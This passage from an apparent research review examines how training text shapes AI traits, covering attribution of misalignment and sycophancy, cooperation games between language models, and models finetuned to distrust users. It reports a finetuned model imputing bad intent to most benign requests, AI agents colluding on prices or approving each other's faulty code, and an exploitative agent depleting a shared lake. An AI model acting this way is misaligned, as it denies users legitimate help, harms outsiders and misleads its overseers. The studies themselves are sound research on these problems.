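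Later work traced traits and values, rather than single replies, to training examples. Tracing a single reply tends to retrieve documents that share its vocabulary, which is a poor guide to the source of a trait like flattery, because flattery can be worded in so many ways. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the reply with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy, and rank examples by how much they appear to strengthen it. They tested the rankings on four finetuning sets in which half the examples were harmless and the rest contained things like bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait, while training on those examples alone generally raised it. A faster version, which only compares each example's internal activity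 with the trait's direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of nearly 20 minutes. The experiment used finetuning examples, so it does not show that the method would find the source of a trait in pretraining.

Results from Vetter and colleagues suggest caution in attributing a model's behaviour to particular human texts. They traced misaligned internal features to pretraining-style web documents about villains and domination, then finetuned models on those documents, each paired with a suitable user request. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, gave misaligned answers at most 4.58% of the time, and at that setting nearly a third of its answers were incoherent. When they instead used requests and answers that a language model had written, inspired by the same documents, the rate rose to 10.42%, with under 10% incoherent. Pairs inspired by random web documents gave 3.96%, so the content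 about villains did contribute to the misalignment. But the human-written text on its own did not reliably produce misaligned answers, even though it usually strengthened the internal feature that the researchers had traced to it.

The reason is unclear. Web pages make odd replies in a conversation, and this format mismatch may have damaged the models before they could show villainous behaviour. Machine-written prose may also have some property that makes it unusually effective. Either way, the result matters for much of the experimental evidence about human conduct, because *Story Imprinting* and many similar studies train models on stories and articles that language models wrote.

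Some attribution work covers a plainly moral subject, animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) cites a study of Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates, which found that the edits affected models' predictions and that concrete language about companies' commitments had more total influence than evaluative scorecards. The paper's own experiments test behaviour instead of tracing the influence of documents. In them, moralised wording shifted models' reasoning about animals more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes did. The two results may be compatible, because concrete language about a company's pledge differs from a concrete description of an animal's conditions, and because text can help a model predict an encyclopedia without changing how it reasons about what is right.

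Even with perfect attribution, a developer would still have to work out what to do next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is especially valuable for explanation, and that the most influential past examples need not be the best ones to train a model on next. A scene of rage might explain an assistant's temper, for example, but the remedy could still be more scenes of people calming down.

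### Changing the text and comparing models

If an experimenter finetunes one model on stories of kindness and another on stories of cruelty, the models will probably behave differently, but the experimenter won't know why. The cruel stories might also be longer, or mostly about soldiers. Matched corpora address this problem by keeping everything but one feature the same. For example, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) started with plans that fixed each document's subject, genre, outline and intended length. A language model then wrote four versions from each plan, which differed in the motive they gave to people who use AI.

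Matching can't remove differences that come with the feature itself. Documents about exploitation are unpleasant to read, and a model might respond to the gloom rather than to how the documents portray people. The researchers therefore trained further models on accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault. The original documents also mentioned AI systems, so the researchers made another version without descriptions of how the AI behaved. The main shift in beliefs about users did not appear with the accounts of blameless misfortune, but it persisted when the descriptions of AI behaviour were removed. Both alternative explanations are therefore much less likely.

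Tracer behaviours, such as mentioning bees or crows in *Story Imprinting*, rule out other sources of influence, because post-training or a side effect of finetuning might make an assistant more patient but would hardly make it bring up crows. Putting two tracers in one training set also lets researchers compare the competing influences of two kinds of character within the same model, so the result doesn't depend on two training runs having gone equally well.

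A dose series varies how much of the text a model reads. The zero dose is the most useful, because it shows what the finetuning does by itself. If the behaviour then grows with the dose, the text is a more credible cause, and the lowest effective dose gives some idea of whether the effect could occur outside a laboratory. Kumar and colleagues used shares from 0 to 100% and found changes in belief at 1%. In pretraining, 1% can be a lot of text. For the small research model that Tice and colleagues built, it would be 5 billion tokens, far more than a finetuning set holds. A model also reads finetuning data last, so no later text dilutes it.

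Researchers use held-out scenarios to test whether the model has learned a disposition or memorised some scenes. The helpers in the sabotage stories of *Story Imprinting* appear in 140 everyday situations, none of which recurs in the tests. The format also changes, from writing a story to holding a conversation. Researchers repeat the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the documents, so that they are less likely to mistake a chance result of one run for an effect of the text.

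### Why the tests disagree

Even with a well-designed training set, researchers need a good test, and tests that seem to measure the same disposition can give different results. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, a model trained on documents about exploitative users scored lower on a questionnaire about trusting people than the models trained on the other three sets. But in a trust game, it sent strangers more money than the original model did.

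Part of the explanation is that a questionnaire asks for a description of behaviour. A model that has just been trained on thousands of articles about selfish users may repeat what it learned from them without acting on it. People can also say one thing and do another, but questionnaires for people are designed for respondents who have a life outside the questionnaire. For a model, a questionnaire may be just another document to continue.

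Forced choices, such as the one between spreadsheets and emotional support in *Story Imprinting*, come closer to measuring conduct because the model has to pick. But a forced choice produces a preference even if the model would not otherwise have expressed one, and it is weak evidence of how strong that preference is. An assistant that picks the comforting task 80% of the time may do the spreadsheet just as well when a user asks for it. Open conversations avoid this problem, but the answers need grading. The usual test for emergent misalignment asks eight questions thirty times each and has a language model grade the replies against fixed thresholds. Vetter and colleagues, who used this test, report criticism that it is unrealistic and sensitive to these design choices. Their rates of 10.42% and 4.58% correspond to 25 and 11 misaligned replies out of 240.

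Choices in games have consequences, but several motives can lead to the same choice. In the trust game, a player starts with $10 and decides how much to send; the amount triples, and the recipient may return some of it. Someone who sends $8 may trust the recipient, be generous or enjoy a gamble. Experimenters can separate these motives by changing the rules. If the recipient can't return anything, trust is irrelevant, and if a random device decides the return, a refusal to send money can't be distrust of a person. Kumar and colleagues found that two models expected almost the same return from an AI user with a good record ($14.90 and $15.20), but one sent about $3.70 and the other about $8.60, which suggests that the expected return alone did not determine how much they sent.

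Long agent tasks, in which a model plans and acts over many steps, can reveal behaviour that a single question can't, such as making a promise in public while planning in private to break it. But the results also depend on other abilities, since a model may fail to cooperate because it has lost track of the agreement. One greedy act at the start can also change everything the other agents do later, so a slight difference in disposition may grow into a large difference in outcome. Some of the finetuned models in *Social Priors* started writing documents in the middle of a simulation, so the researchers gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning on tool use before it entered the simulation. This reduced the failures, but the models in the simulation then differed slightly from the ones that had filled in the questionnaire.

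Which of these tests is best depends on what the assistant will be used for. A questionnaire is probably a fair guide to what an assistant will tell a student who asks whether people can be trusted. For an assistant that negotiates with suppliers, I would rely much more on a long task that resembles the work than on a questionnaire.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple formula that reads a property from a model's internal activity. To build one for truth, researchers record the activity while the model processes statements they know to be true or false, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. Kumar and colleagues did this with statements about cities and Spanish translations, using the model as it was before finetuning. They then applied the same direction to the finetuned models, and found that each represented the claims in its own documents as truer than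 the rival claims. The probe was built without any statements about AI users, so it could not simply have learned the documents' vocabulary. The result makes it less likely that the models were only reciting, a possibility that a questionnaire could not have ruled out.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Steering tests for this by adding a direction to the model's internal activity and observing whether its behaviour changes. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 promising features in each of four models, and only a fifth produced misalignment when strengthened. The amount that finetuning had shifted a feature did not predict how well steering with it worked. The most visible internal change may therefore be a by-product, and a probe result needs an accompanying steering experiment before it counts as evidence about causes.

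### Comparing cooperation, care and conflict

These methods could in principle rank broad kinds of human conduct, such as cooperation, care and conflict. *Social Priors* has much of the design needed to do this, but it compares the motives of AI users instead.

Such a study would need situations in which all three could occur. Suppose two people run a bakery and one arrives late after a night with a sick child. They might divide the remaining work as they had agreed, her partner might send her home to sleep and do her share, or he might dock her pay and start an argument. These versions change the conduct but keep the setting and characters the same. The partner's resemblance to an assistant is harder to hold constant, since he is more like one when he sends her home than when he docks her pay. The affinity effect would therefore favour care, and might explain a stronger result for it. Giving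 the partner the same patient manner in both versions until he decides would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The researchers would also have to choose between using equal doses of text about each behaviour and using natural doses, which match how common each behaviour is in human writing. Equal doses measure transfer, the effect of a given amount of text. Natural doses measure transfer and presence together, so they may rank the behaviours differently. If conflict were ten times as common as care in human writing, but each document about conflict had a fifth of the effect, conflict would have twice the influence overall, assuming that effects add up. The researchers could check that assumption by testing a series of doses.

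Every model should then take every test, including games about shared resources, conversations with people in distress, and long tasks in which somebody obstructs the assistant. Stories about care would presumably make an assistant more caring, so it would be more informative to learn whether they also make it less likely to retaliate, and whether stories about conflict make it worse at cooperating. Four sets of stories, including a neutral one, at three doses each, plus a shared zero dose, would give 13 conditions. Training each with three random seeds would require 39 models, which is feasible for finetuning. Testing persistence would cost far more, because the stories would have to be added during pretraining or midtraining and each model put through post-training before the tests.

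The tests would still have no common unit. Ten more fish left in a lake can't be compared with one fewer cruel reply until somebody decides how much each matters, and they should decide before seeing the results.

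## Cooperation and reciprocity

Comparing cooperation, care and conflict requires a way to score each, and cooperation has the best-developed one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) define cooperating as giving up an amount c so that someone else gets a larger benefit b. Everyone gains if everyone cooperates, but each person would gain more by accepting help and giving none.

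People cooperate for different reasons, even when their actions look the same. Suppose a farmer lends a neighbour her trailer at harvest. This is altruism if she accepts the inconvenience for his sake and expects nothing back, so that she would lend it even if he were emigrating the next day and nobody would ever hear of it. It is direct reciprocity if she lends it because he mended her fence in spring, or might do so next spring. It is indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation, if she lends it because he has helped other people in the village, or because the village will hear about it if she refuses.

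### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

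Repeating the game lets players respond to each other. A simple way to do so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. These are the totals after ten rounds:

| Player A | Player B | A's total | B's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Defects in round 10 only | Always cooperates | 32 | 27 | 59 |
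| Always defects | Always defects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If A defects in round 10, the last round, A gains 2 points, B loses 3, and B has no chance to respond. If both players expect this, both will defect in that round. Cooperating in round 9 then won't be rewarded in round 10, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

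It needs a known last round. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that B plays a "grim trigger", which means cooperating until A defects and then defecting for ever. If A always cooperates, A can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, A gets 5 points this round and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Defecting gains A 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so A needs to expect at least one later round on average, which is the average when δ = 0.5. If the temptation were 7 points instead of 5, A would need to expect at least two later rounds, and δ would have to be at least two thirds.

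The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who each expect the other to always defect have no reason to cooperate, however long the game lasts. The outcome depends on what the players expect of each other, and a language model could have picked up such expectations from human text.

### How 25 models played

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the one above. The prompts replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds. In the games that measure cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

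Affonso compares this with a human average of about 37%, but that figure comes from single-round prisoner's dilemmas, and the models mostly played ten rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a closer baseline. In that study, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Google's Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%) and Gemini 3 Pro (56.2%) look about as cooperative as people with a fixed partner, though the two studies used different opponents.

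The drop from 56.1% to 28.5% is what direct reciprocity predicts, since a changing partner can't return the favour. Most of the models in the same study showed no comparable drop. Among these, Gemma had the largest fall, from 93% to 88%, while Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. A model can therefore cooperate more often than humans but lack the sensitivity to the partner that makes human cooperation reciprocal.

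The models in Affonso's study differed much less in coordination games, where both players do best by matching their choices. Their success rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of only 0.06. Scores for thinking several steps ahead ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of 0.11.

In the last round of such games, people cooperate only 10 to 20% of the time. Affonso finds three patterns among the models. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still did so 56.9% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9%, stayed above 54% up to round 9, and then fell to zero. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% throughout.

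Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself. But Opus 4.6's cooperation depended heavily on what its opponent had done. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. Some of its opponents were programmed to defect. If about 59% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, those two rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round 10. The model might therefore have kept following the same rule regardless of the game ending. Affonso allows for this, noting that the models may not tend to apply backward induction to cooperation. The Gemini models' sudden drop to zero in the last round is easier to interpret, because it is hard to explain unless they were taking the end into account.

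### Does post-training decide how cooperative a model is?

Affonso attributes the models' similar strategic skill to developers training on much the same mathematical and logical text, and their differences in cooperativeness to each developer's post-training. If this is right, human cooperation in the training text has little influence on what an assistant does, so it would rate low on persistence, one of the four tests.

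The study can't establish this, because it didn't vary training data or include base models. Developers' pretraining data also differs, so a difference between developers may come from pretraining or from later training. Some comparisons over time also mix models of different sizes. The reported 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI is from GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) to the smaller GPT-5 Nano (1.5%). Among the Mini models alone, cooperation fell eightfold, to 6.3%, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The frontier models also played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, whereas the cheaper models played one another too.

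It is also doubtful that skill is separate from cooperativeness. Against tit-for-tat, a model that always defects scores 14 points, while one that always cooperates scores 30. Refusing to cooperate, as GPT-5 Nano does, is therefore a poor strategy against many opponents, even for a selfish player.

The agreement on strategic skill may also depend on how well known the games are. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, gave four openly available models 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. They counted how often play came close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The best model came close in 42% of games and the worst in none. These models are older than most of Affonso's, so newer ones may do better, but tests using only textbook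 games would not have shown the gap.

In the same experiments, the wording of the options seemed to affect how the models played. When the options in the prisoner's dilemma were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the models had to answer at once, the three larger models cooperated in every round. They no longer did so when the labels were neutral. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changed the result, and Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. The models had apparently reacted to a word that people use with approval, with little regard to what they would lose by cooperating, and an assistant that handles a real contract will seldom see an option labelled "Cooperate".

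*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests Affonso's explanation most directly. The study compared seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages: the base model, after training on example conversations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In one game, players could keep a unit of money or put it into a pool that grew and was then shared equally among all players, including those who had put in nothing. The table shows how often players contributed, on average, when they could see the last 40 rounds.

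| Model family | Base model | After example conversations | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Llama/Tülu | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Average cooperation falls from 58% in the base models to 37% in the final models, but only because three base models started near 100%. Cooperation rose in the other four families. Post-training can evidently raise or lower cooperation a lot, which supports that half of Affonso's explanation. In a shared-resource game, however, the final model cooperated less than the base model in all seven families, so the decline is not limited to the three that started near 100%.

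Liu and colleagues varied each player's return on a contributed unit from 0.8 down to 0.4, and the first three base models contributed just as often at 0.4 as at 0.8. The Mistral base model contributed about 48% of the time at every return, which looks like random choice. These results don't show that the models learned generosity from human text, because a player who ignores the return may not have understood the game, or may prefer one answer for a reason unrelated to cooperation. After post-training, the Llama family did respond to the return, and its contributions fell from 45% at the highest return to 18% at the lowest. Here post-training seems to have supplied some of the strategic competence that Affonso attributes to pretraining.

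Post-trained models were also more sensitive to past rounds. Across six games, showing players the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in models trained on example conversations and 11 points after the final stage of training. The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round, far above the threshold for cooperation in games like these, so too short a game can't explain the decline. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which one player stops cooperating after a defection, the other sees this and stops too, and neither readily starts again. A test with a single question would miss this effect. In the pool game, the final stage of training raised contributions by 9 points when there was only one round but had no average effect in repeated play.

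Base models seem to have learned a good deal about how people reciprocate. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted the human choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained models usually did better, and their predictions were closer to the textbook solution. The researchers argue that this is because post-training shifts a model towards behaviour that people endorse, while repeated games bring out what people actually do, including bluffing and retaliating.

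This result is about representing behaviour, and a base model wouldn't necessarily play the way it predicts. Still, the three studies together suggest a different division from Affonso's, in which pretraining supplies knowledge of how people treat each other over time, while post-training largely determines how much an assistant cooperates and adds some of its strategic skill. The evidence for both effects of post-training comes mostly from small models, and nobody has yet varied the amount of cooperation in pretraining data and then run the full post-training.

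### Judging people who refuse to help

An assistant can also affect cooperation without playing any game, because people ask it about each other. Suppose a user asks whether his sister was selfish for refusing another loan to a cousin who never repays anyone. The answer depends on a rule for judging people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation, and indirect reciprocity depends heavily on this rule.

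Pires and colleagues put 43,200 cases to 21 models released up to early 2025. In each case, one person helps or refuses to help another. The model is told whether the second person has a good or bad reputation, then labels the first person good or bad. Nearly all the models labelled people good for helping someone with a good reputation and bad for refusing. Their judgments differed when the recipient had a bad reputation, for which there are four possible rules.

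| Rule | Helping a person of bad repute | Refusing a person of bad repute | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Models from one developer could differ widely, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so the text they shared probably did not determine how they judged. Nearly all the models' judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and more strongly with the setting.

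The last column comes from a simulated population of 100 people who repeatedly decide whether to help one another. Some always help, some never do, and some help only people in good standing. Everyone judges by the same rule, and people tend to copy whoever is doing well. The recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. Image scoring does poorly because the sister loses her good standing if she refuses the cousin, which gives people a reason to keep lending to him. Under shunning, anyone who deals with a person in bad standing falls into bad standing too, whatever they do, so bad standing spreads.

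The order changes when people form their own opinions instead of sharing a public record. Llama 3.3 70B's rule then produced almost no cooperation. Suppose half the village thinks the cousin is a cheat and the other half has heard nothing against him. Under stern judging, the first half thinks well of the sister for refusing to help him, the second half thinks badly of her, and they then disagree in the same way about anyone who helps her. Under image scoring, her reputation depends only on what she did, so disagreement about the cousin affects it less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation with or without a public record.

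The researchers also told some of the models that their judgements could influence other people and that their goal was to maximise cooperation. These models then moved towards image scoring, which is reasonable if reputations are private but does worse than two of the other rules if they are public. Telling a model to promote cooperation is evidently not enough unless it also works out how reputations spread.

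The simulation assumes that everybody fully adopts one model's rule, but real people argue with advice and often ignore it. Its figures are therefore more useful for ranking the rules than for forecasting. But millions of people can consult the same few assistants, so even a slight tendency in their advice to condemn every refusal could make it harder for people to say no to those who exploit them.

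### When cooperation does harm

These results count against training an assistant to cooperate whatever happens, and the problem is clearer when an agent negotiates on someone's behalf. Suppose a small bakery uses an AI agent to buy flour every month, and the supplier's agent has learned that it accepts any price that comes with an apology. The bakery's agent is like the player in the ten-round game who always cooperates with a constant defector and gets 0 points while the defector gets 50. Giving away one's own money may be generous, but the agent is giving away the baker's money without the baker's agreement. Tit-for-tat would limit the loss. It gets 9 points against a constant defector, who gets only 14, and it still gets 30 against a partner who cooperates.

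Some current models ask for too little when they bargain. In Affonso's study, two players each name a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100. The Anthropic models asked for 32 to 41, which is safe and polite but leaves less than half for whoever they represent. Affonso also finds that, across models, willingness to cooperate does not predict how much a model demands. If so, developers could in principle train an assistant both to keep its agreements and to ask for a fair share.

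Conditional cooperation can turn out badly for both sides. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their one defecting model with each of the larger ones, the larger model's cooperation collapsed. This protects the larger model from exploitation, but both players then earn 1 point a round. A little forgiveness helps if the defection was a mistake, such as a late delivery that the supplier's agent recorded wrongly.

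Price fixing raises a different objection, because here the cooperation succeeds. Two petrol stations might play the same game, where "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting the other. If both cooperate, they make 6 points a round between them instead of 2. If drivers lose 5 points as a result (an invented figure), the stations' gain of 4 points is smaller than the drivers' loss, yet the stations would get full marks on a test that counts cooperative moves. The threat of permanent retaliation keeps their arrangement going just as it would keep two farmers sharing a well. Collusion can also arise without anyone intending it. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs that learned by reinforcement arrived at collusive prices without being instructed to.

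The usual games can't be used to measure this harm because they include only the players. An AI reviewer that approves another agent's faulty code, and has its own faulty code approved in return, would also look like an excellent reciprocator. Whether an act of cooperation is good depends partly on who is outside the arrangement and how it harms them, so text that teaches cooperation should include people who refuse to join in. Because assistants more readily adopt traits from characters who resemble them, a useful example might be a friendly and competent sales manager who helps a rival firm during a flood, then declines to discuss prices with it a month later.

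## Trust and beliefs about what people are like

Whether people cooperate depends partly on what they believe about each other, and an AI assistant could pick up such beliefs from human text without imitating the people it describes. Similarly, someone who reads about telephone fraud every week may stop answering unknown numbers without becoming more likely to commit fraud. "Belief" here means only that the assistant answers and acts as if a claim were true.

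Text about bad conduct can therefore influence an assistant in a second way. The affinity effect predicts that an assistant will rarely copy swindlers in the news, because they are very unlike it. But stories about them may still affect what it expects of the people it talks to, since that effect doesn't depend on resemblance. The fact that newspapers cover murder more than heart disease might influence an assistant's beliefs more than its behaviour.

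### A guess before the evidence

A social prior is a model's general expectation about people's intentions before it has evidence about a particular person. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a letter urging an elderly customer to move her savings this week, and swindlers are twenty times as likely as other users to ask for such a letter. If the assistant's prior is that one user in a thousand is a swindler, it should now put the probability that this user is one at about 2%, but if its prior is that half of all users are swindlers, the same request should bring that probability to about 95%.

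*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how trustworthy GPT-4.1 expects people to be. The model saw a few exchanges between earlier players and made predictions, which became the evidence for the next round, until the predictions stabilised. The results closely matched a meta-analysis of games between people, though they predicted GPT-4.1's own choices better than the human figures did. GPT-4.1's training data presumably included published research on these games, so the match doesn't show that the model learned its expectations from everyday human conduct.

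Kumar and colleagues asked five leading models what people use AI for, and all five attributed the largest share of use to legitimate personal goals. Current training apparently doesn't normally make models cynical about users, so the researchers had to create that cynicism to study its effects.

### Four accounts of the same users

They compiled 1,625 scenarios from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, each with a user's occupation and a task, and used the same scenarios in all four of their sets of training documents. In one scenario, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. In the prosocial version, she wants to make the product accessible to people with severe motor impairments. In the self-advancing version, she wants to advance her career by legitimate means. In the task-focused version, she just needs to finish the document, and in the antisocial version,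 she is exaggerating the project's prospects to get money out of her superiors. Each document also presents its motive as the usual one among AI users.

The researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on each kind of document, using about 12,000 documents per copy. The original model endorsed claims that users are mainly exploitative 6.7% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the antisocial model. On a five-point scale, trust fell from 4.0 to 1.7 for people in general and from 3.7 to 1.0, the lowest possible score, for AI users. Although the documents were about users, the antisocial model also rated the world as less good and less safe, and AI companies as less ethical than other companies.

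The truth probe had rated each model's own account of users as truer than the rival accounts. To check this, the researchers negated the claims. In all 12 finetuned models, the rating of the model's own account then fell and the ratings of the others rose, as expected if the models treated their training text as true.

Surprisingly little text shifted the model's stated beliefs. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training tokens, the model saw only about 130 different ones, roughly three times each, yet endorsement was 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. Behaviour followed the amount of antisocial text less closely. In a trust game, the model sent a stranger $4.38 on average after training with 1% antisocial text and $3.51 after training with 100%, a small difference given how much more of it the model had read.

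### Ten dollars and a stranger

In the trust game, one player starts with $10. Suppose she sends $4 to a stranger and keeps $6. The $4 triples to $12, and the stranger returns $5 and keeps $7. She ends with $11, so trusting him earned her a dollar, and together they have $18 instead of $10. If he had returned nothing, she would have ended with $6.

In general, if she sends s dollars and the stranger returns a fraction r of the tripled amount, she ends with

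10 − s + 3rs = 10 + s(3r − 1).

Sending money makes a profit only if r is more than one third. In the example r is 5/12, which is slightly more. A player who cared only about her own expected winnings would send everything if she expected r to be above a third, and nothing if she expected it to be below.

Kumar and colleagues asked the models how much they would expect back if they sent the full $10, so they would break even at $10. The antisocial model expected $7.04 from an AI user, compared with $10.60 for the original model. But the antisocial model sent an unfamiliar AI user $3.01, while the original model sent $0.42. It may have been somewhat more generous, or just less consistent, since it also gave away some money in a version where it could get nothing back.

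The results are easier to interpret when the models had a record of ten earlier exchanges. The table shows the average number of dollars sent. In the last two rows, a random device decides how much the sender gets back, but the other player still keeps the rest.

| Who decides the return | Record | Original model | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
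| AI user | Generous | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Person | Exploitative | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Random device | Generous | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Random device | Exploitative | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

After the exploitative record, the antisocial model sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device with the same history, so its caution was about people rather than losing money. Sending nothing to either would have been wiser, since their records were equally bad. People can be similarly inconsistent, since many mind being cheated more than losing a bet. The model was also especially cautious with AI users, the group in its training documents, sending those with a generous record about half as much as other people with the same record.

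The prosocial model sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten. More evidence of bad faith should not increase trust, so the model may have misread the longer record. But the game can't rule out that it gave the money away knowingly.

The researchers repeated the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and only part of the pattern held. The prosocial version again sent a stranger more than the antisocial version did ($3.40 against $1.10), but it expected slightly less back ($12.60 against $13.20). That weakens the explanation that it sent more because it expected more in return. With the exploitative record, antisocial OLMo still sent more to a device than to a person ($3.50 against $1.50). But prosocial OLMo sent the device $6.50, more than the antisocial version did, whereas with Qwen the antisocial version sent the device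 more. The general effect on how much models send to people seems more reliable than any detailed explanation of it.

### Suspicion in ordinary conversation

Few users will play a trust game with an assistant, but all of them make requests that it could misread. Kumar and colleagues gave models benign, ambiguous and malicious requests for the same tasks. The antisocial model attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests and 99% of the ambiguous ones. No other model exceeded 2% for benign requests or 23% for ambiguous ones.

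They also put five earlier requests from the same fictional user before the new one. A college teacher, for example, had asked for a lesson outline either to help students of different abilities or to give his class an unfair edge over neighbouring ones. In the other three finetuned models, a history of exploitative requests raised suspicion of ambiguous requests by 26 to 29 percentage points compared with a history of helpful ones. In the antisocial model, the type of history made no difference. The model was already so suspicious that a bad history could hardly add to it, but a good history didn't reduce its suspicion either, so an honest user would have had no obvious way to earn its trust.

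The antisocial model was also the least sycophantic, or least inclined to flatter users or avoid telling them unwelcome things. In one of the 300 advice queries, a woman asks whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on an engine repair, since she already does so much for him. The original model described her as unappreciated and looking for balance, while the antisocial model described her as using the repair for "emotional leverage", to punish him. Language about manipulation or advantage appeared in 36% of the antisocial model's descriptions of users and in at most 8% of the other models' descriptions. OLMo showed much the same pattern.

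The sycophancy score measures how much a reply validates the user, how indirect it is and whether it accepts the user's framing. A cold reply can therefore score as less sycophantic even if it is wrong about the user. The woman with the broken-down car needs an adviser who can tell her if she is being unfair but doesn't assume she is blackmailing her husband.

### Five agents and a lake

Kumar and colleagues studied how social priors affect a group by simulating five agents who fish a lake for up to twelve months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, find out what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100.

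| Group | Qwen groups reaching month 12 | OLMo groups reaching month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A single antisocial agent was enough to ruin every group, and the Qwen groups with one lasted 3.7 months on average. In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons and the others took 10 each, leaving about 37 tons, which doubled to 73. Even if the antisocial agent then took only 10 tons a month like the others, the lake would be empty in the third month. To save it, all five would have to cut their catches to about 7 tons each.

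The other agents were not good at calculating a safe limit. In one run, the antisocial agent took 25 tons, apologised and proposed a limit of 15 tons each. The others agreed, although the lake then held 70 tons and could sustain catches of only 7 tons each. The rules also didn't let them fine or exclude anyone. The collapses therefore show how much damage one exploitative agent can do to trusting partners who can only talk. A group that could calculate and enforce a safe limit might have survived.

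Five original Qwen models did just as well as the group with one prosocial agent, so that group's good result doesn't show that the prosocial agent helped. Groups made up entirely of prosocial models were worse than the original ones at keeping fish in the lake. Only 36% of their discussion was negotiation, compared with 79% in the original groups, so they may have relied on goodwill where they needed an agreement. The finetuning may also have made them less competent, since some agents still produced passages in the style of their training documents.

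### Distrust or imitation?

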